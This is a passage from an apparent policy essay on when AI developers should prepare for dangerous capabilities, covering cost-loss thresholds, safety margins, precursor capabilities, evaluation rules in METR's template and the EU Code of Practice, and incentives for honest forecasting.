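Both the cost and the loss in the rule are open to dispute. If the cost is $50 million, the threshold is 50% for a loss of $100 million and 0.05% for a loss of $100 billion. People who agree about the forecast could therefore disagree about whether to act on it. The cost is disputed too, because a delay that seems minor to a regulator may lose a company its lead.

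*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) shows that researchers are still far from a settled estimate of the loss. It bases its misuse thresholds on expected harm and proposes a minimum threshold for cyber risk, but its numbers are still uncertain in important ways. Data on biological risk is even scarcer, and a key missing input is expert estimates of how much a model helps at each stage of an attack.

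The loss may also have no agreed upper limit. Stephenson's analysis assumes an upper limit, a constant probability and independent events, and none of these assumptions fits AI well. If someone treats human extinction as an infinite loss, C / L is zero, and the rule justifies every precaution that might help, however expensive, so it can't be used to choose between them.

One alternative is to look for measures that are worthwhile under many assumptions. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose this for governments. They imagine a varied set of AI crises, rate how useful each government measure would be in each crisis, and compare how the measures rank under several decision rules. One rule favours measures that help without backfiring, and another counts only the worst crises.

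In their pilot, mobilising government institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every rule. If that result holds, a government could start on both before agreeing on probabilities or on how much risk to accept. The main exception was a rule that counted only measures able to stop a crisis outright. It put mobilising institutions almost at the bottom. The evidence is limited because the team rated only 13 of 65 measures, each at most twice, and the team treats the ranking as tentative.

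Broad preparation also helps when a forecast is only roughly right. Mengesha and colleagues point out that pandemic influenza topped Britain's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations did not account for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. A developer that expects danger from hacking might favour isolated test environments, which would also help if a model misbehaved in some other way.

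### Safety margins and test intervals

A safety margin replaces the starting date with a starting level. The developer begins the upgrade when a model reaches a level far enough below the threshold to leave time to finish:

Starting level = threshold / 2^(t/d)

Here d is the doubling time and t is the time the developer needs. That includes the interval between tests, because a model could pass the starting level the day after a test. For the invented 64-hour threshold and 12-month upgrade, the levels are:

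| Doubling time | Tests every month | Tests every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3.2 hours | 1.0 hour |
| 4 months | 6.7 hours | 2.8 hours |
| 7 months | 17.7 hours | 10.8 hours |

The current model, at 8 hours, is already past every level except the two levels for the slowest growth. Frequent testing helps a great deal when growth is fast, and the simplest tests are quick enough to allow it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report on industry practice by the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading developers, estimates that mostly automated comparisons with earlier models take days. Closer tests of specific dangerous skills take a few days to a couple of weeks.

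The margin also has to cover errors in the tests themselves. Under the EU's Code of Practice, as Samwald and colleagues set it out, a margin must account for testers failing to elicit a model's full capabilities, later improvements in those capabilities, and people getting around the safeguards. The company must describe the margin in its report on the model, and the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate its case for proceeding. The Code doesn't set a size for the margin. The Frontier Model Forum suggests treating test results as valid only for a limited time, because elicitation keeps improving after release.

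Developers can also schedule tests by compute, which they know in advance. METR's template for developers behind the leaders requires a full evaluation for any model with four times the effective compute of the last one evaluated, and at least every six months. The six-month limit is meant to catch improvements from better post-training. Before a developer makes a leading model larger, it must also write a safety case arguing that the next increase won't cross a threshold for which it lacks safeguards. An outside body must approve the safety case, and the developer may not train beyond the point the safety case covers.

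That argument matters most for a big jump in compute. A run with ten times the compute of the last model reaches four times that model's compute about 40% of the way through, when testers have only a partly trained model to examine. The template therefore calls for scaling laws that relate scores on dangerous tasks to compute and to elicitation effort. The size of a safe increase then has to be forecast, which is the problem that led Anthropic to drop its fixed buffer.

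### Precursor capabilities

Testers can also watch for an easier skill that should appear before the dangerous one. A model can probably write simple programs before it can hide a back door in complicated software, so they could treat simple programming as an early warning.

In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) examine what must be true for this to work. Both were at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about advanced AI. The precursor must be necessary for the dangerous skill, or a model could gain the skill without it. The gap between the two must be large enough for a scheduled test to fall inside it. Testers also need a task that measures the precursor properly, and they must get the model to perform as well as it can.

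Barnett and Thiergart argue that nobody can rigorously justify the first two assumptions, because researchers understand too little about how skills arise to know which must come first. The precursor and the dangerous skill might appear together if both depend on some third ability. Forecasters could earn trust through a good record, but in 2024 they had none, and there may be few model generations left in which to build one. Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish and defend such assumptions, and outside experts to review them. They think development should stop if the defence is inadequate.

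This is a strong argument against treating a missing precursor as proof of safety, but a weaker one against using a precursor as a warning. A developer that sees a precursor has reason to start work even if its link to the dangerous capability is only probable, since a modest probability is enough under the cost rule. The requirement to stop is also very demanding because, according to the paper itself, developers could not meet it for risks from models acting on their own.

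Newer evidence shows that precursors can forecast a skill in a simple case. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, trained 30 small language models that differed only in their random starting point. The study tried to predict induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. The precursor was an internal component that looks back at the previous token. It formed a median of 975 training steps before the skill appeared, about 15% of the run. A rule based on training loss was equally good at predicting the order in which the runs would gain the skill, but it gave only 50 steps' warning.

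Howe then applied the forecasting rule, unchanged, to two new set-ups. The skill appeared within the predicted interval in 10 of 10 runs in one and 9 of 10 in the other. Howe also designed an artificial language in which looking back at the previous token was useful in itself, and blocked ten models from learning induction. The precursor formed in all ten, so every alarm was false. When the alarm required an early sign of the skill itself as well as the precursor, there were no false alarms and it still gave 1,900 steps' warning.

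These models were tiny, and researchers already understood how induction works inside them. Nobody has a comparable account of how a model learns to break into a hardened network. The warning also comes during training. Across 80 runs, the precursor appeared about 84% of the way to the skill. If the same ratio held in a large run and the skill emerged on day 50, the developer would have eight days' notice, which is enough time to restrict access or pause the run but far too little for a 12-month upgrade.

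### When a capability cannot be ruled out

A developer can also treat a threshold as crossed unless it has good evidence that the model is below it. Anthropic and OpenAI have done this, and METR's template explains what the evidence should look like. Testers look for a task that anyone with the dangerous ability could almost certainly do, and try to show that the model can't do it. They have to work as hard to get the model to succeed as a determined attacker would. If they can't rule the ability out, the developer must add the safeguards or halt.

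The template also asks developers to publish two sets of scores. The developer is confident that a model scoring below the lower set lacks the ability. The higher set is its best estimate of how a model with the ability would score. Suppose these are 30% and 70% on some test. A model that scores 45% probably lacks the ability, but the developer can't rule it out, so the safeguards are due. For planning, the developer therefore needs to forecast when a model will pass 30%, which is easier to check than a forecast of when models will become dangerous.

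This rule protects against overconfidence, but it can leave a company in doubt for a long time, as OpenAI has been about whether its High rating in biology is warranted. Better tests can shorten the uncertainty, and without them the rule gradually becomes a requirement to apply safeguards to every leading model.

### Who pays for mistakes

The costs of a false alarm and a miss fall on different people.

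| | False alarm | Miss |
|---|---|---|
| Leading developer | Early or wasted spending, delay, ground lost to rivals | Emergency work, a halted release, liability; most of the harm falls on others |
| Regulator | Lost credibility; companies pay most of the bill | Harm to the public, and blame for failing to act |
| Smaller firm | The same fixed costs out of a much smaller budget | Possibly ruin for the firm; the harm to others can be just as large |

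If a miss would do $1 billion of damage but cost the developer only $200 million, the developer's probability threshold for spending $50 million on preparation is 25%, while society's is 5%. Between those thresholds, a self-interested company will wait when the public would want it to prepare. This is the best argument for having a rule. A regulator has the opposite bias, because it gets blamed for a miss but loses little from a false alarm. The Frontier Model Forum reports that companies may choose to test too many models in depth rather than too few, because missing a harmful capability is worse than running an extra test. But an extra test costs little, and companies may not be as cautious when the precaution is a long delay.

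$50 million is 0.5% of a year's revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion, and half for one that takes in $100 million. Smaller firms can usually take a cheaper route by showing that their model scores consistently below one that testers have already judged safe. This comparison can fail for specialised models, so METR's template for firms behind the frontier excludes any model specially trained on chemical or biological data from the lighter treatment.

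The EU's Code is similarly lenient with small firms. According to Samwald and colleagues, these firms can give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help. The Code also exempts a developer of any size from the security commitments if its model is less capable than one anybody can download. That is sensible, since a thief would gain little from stealing such a model.

### Making forecasts honest

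A company that expects a forecast to bring new duties has a reason to make it reassuring. A regulator could respond by having the company file its forecast before training, along with details like those on Belfield's list. The regulator could then score the forecast against the results.

The Brier score rewards honesty up to a point. If a forecaster believes the probability is p but reports r, the expected score is:

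p(1 − p) + (r − p)^2

The second part is the penalty for misreporting. Someone who believes 30% and reports 5% worsens their expected score from 0.21 to 0.27, a difference that would show up over many forecasts. But suppose a reported probability above 5% triggers the $50 million upgrade. A company that believes 6% and reports 4% avoids the expense and worsens its expected score by only 0.0004, which is too little for any regulator to detect.

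A regulator should therefore avoid attaching an expensive duty to a company's own probability. It could use independent forecasts to trigger the duty, as Abaluck proposes, or base the company's safety margin on its forecasting record. For example, if a company's models have typically had time horizons 50% longer than it predicted, it could have to begin work at a predicted 43 hours instead of 64, on top of any other margin. The Code's instruction to consider the accuracy of past assessments allows this. The company could shrink its margin by forecasting too high, but the higher forecasts would also require it to prepare earlier.

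The filing has to be hard to change afterwards. Howe put each prediction and scoring rule in a public, time-stamped record before the data existed, and reported the predictions that failed. Some developers already write down their test methods in advance, but the Frontier Model Forum cautions that testers often discover flaws in an experiment only while running it. A regulator could allow dated corrections as long as the company keeps the original. The regulator could also keep the filing confidential until the model's release to protect commercial secrets.

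Companies and forecasters have already tried parts of this. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* repeats an exercise in which the group's staff recorded their 2025 predictions and later compared them with events. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* sets safety goals and reports whether the company met them. In April 2026, it recorded that the company had finished an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. A company controls whether it finishes a report, so goals like this are easier to meet than capability forecasts are to get right, but the same kind of public log would work for both.

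The company shouldn't be the only judge of whether its forecast was right. If it forecasts that a model will stay below a threshold and then decides whether the model did, it can declare the forecast correct even when it wasn't. The filing should therefore also predict scores on tests that outsiders will run.

A regulator also has to tolerate warnings that don't come true. If a company gives a 40% chance of a crossing, there should be no crossing six times out of ten. If officials treat each of those six cases as a mistake, or respond to every warning with a pause, the company's next forecast will be lower. The Code helps a little, because it treats what companies tell the AI Office about future developments as confidential and "subject to change". Penalties make more sense for missing or altered records. A company that constantly issues warnings needs no separate penalty, because its Brier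 score will show that its warnings carry little information.

A cautious forecast can also prevent the outcome it predicts. If a company expects a model to be dangerously good at virology and removes the relevant training data, it should record the change and file a new forecast for the altered run.

Companies that have signed the Code have begun to discuss forecasting with the European Commission. CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation* reports that participants in a taskforce meeting considered combining companies' estimates into an industry-wide view. This would let a company contribute without revealing its own plans, and averaging usually improves accuracy. But if four companies expect to reach a tier in 18 months and a fifth expects to reach it in six, the median is still 18 months, and the regulator would miss the only warning that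 called for immediate action. The AI Office could publish the combined figure and keep each company's estimate on file, so that it can act on individual estimates and later score their accuracy.
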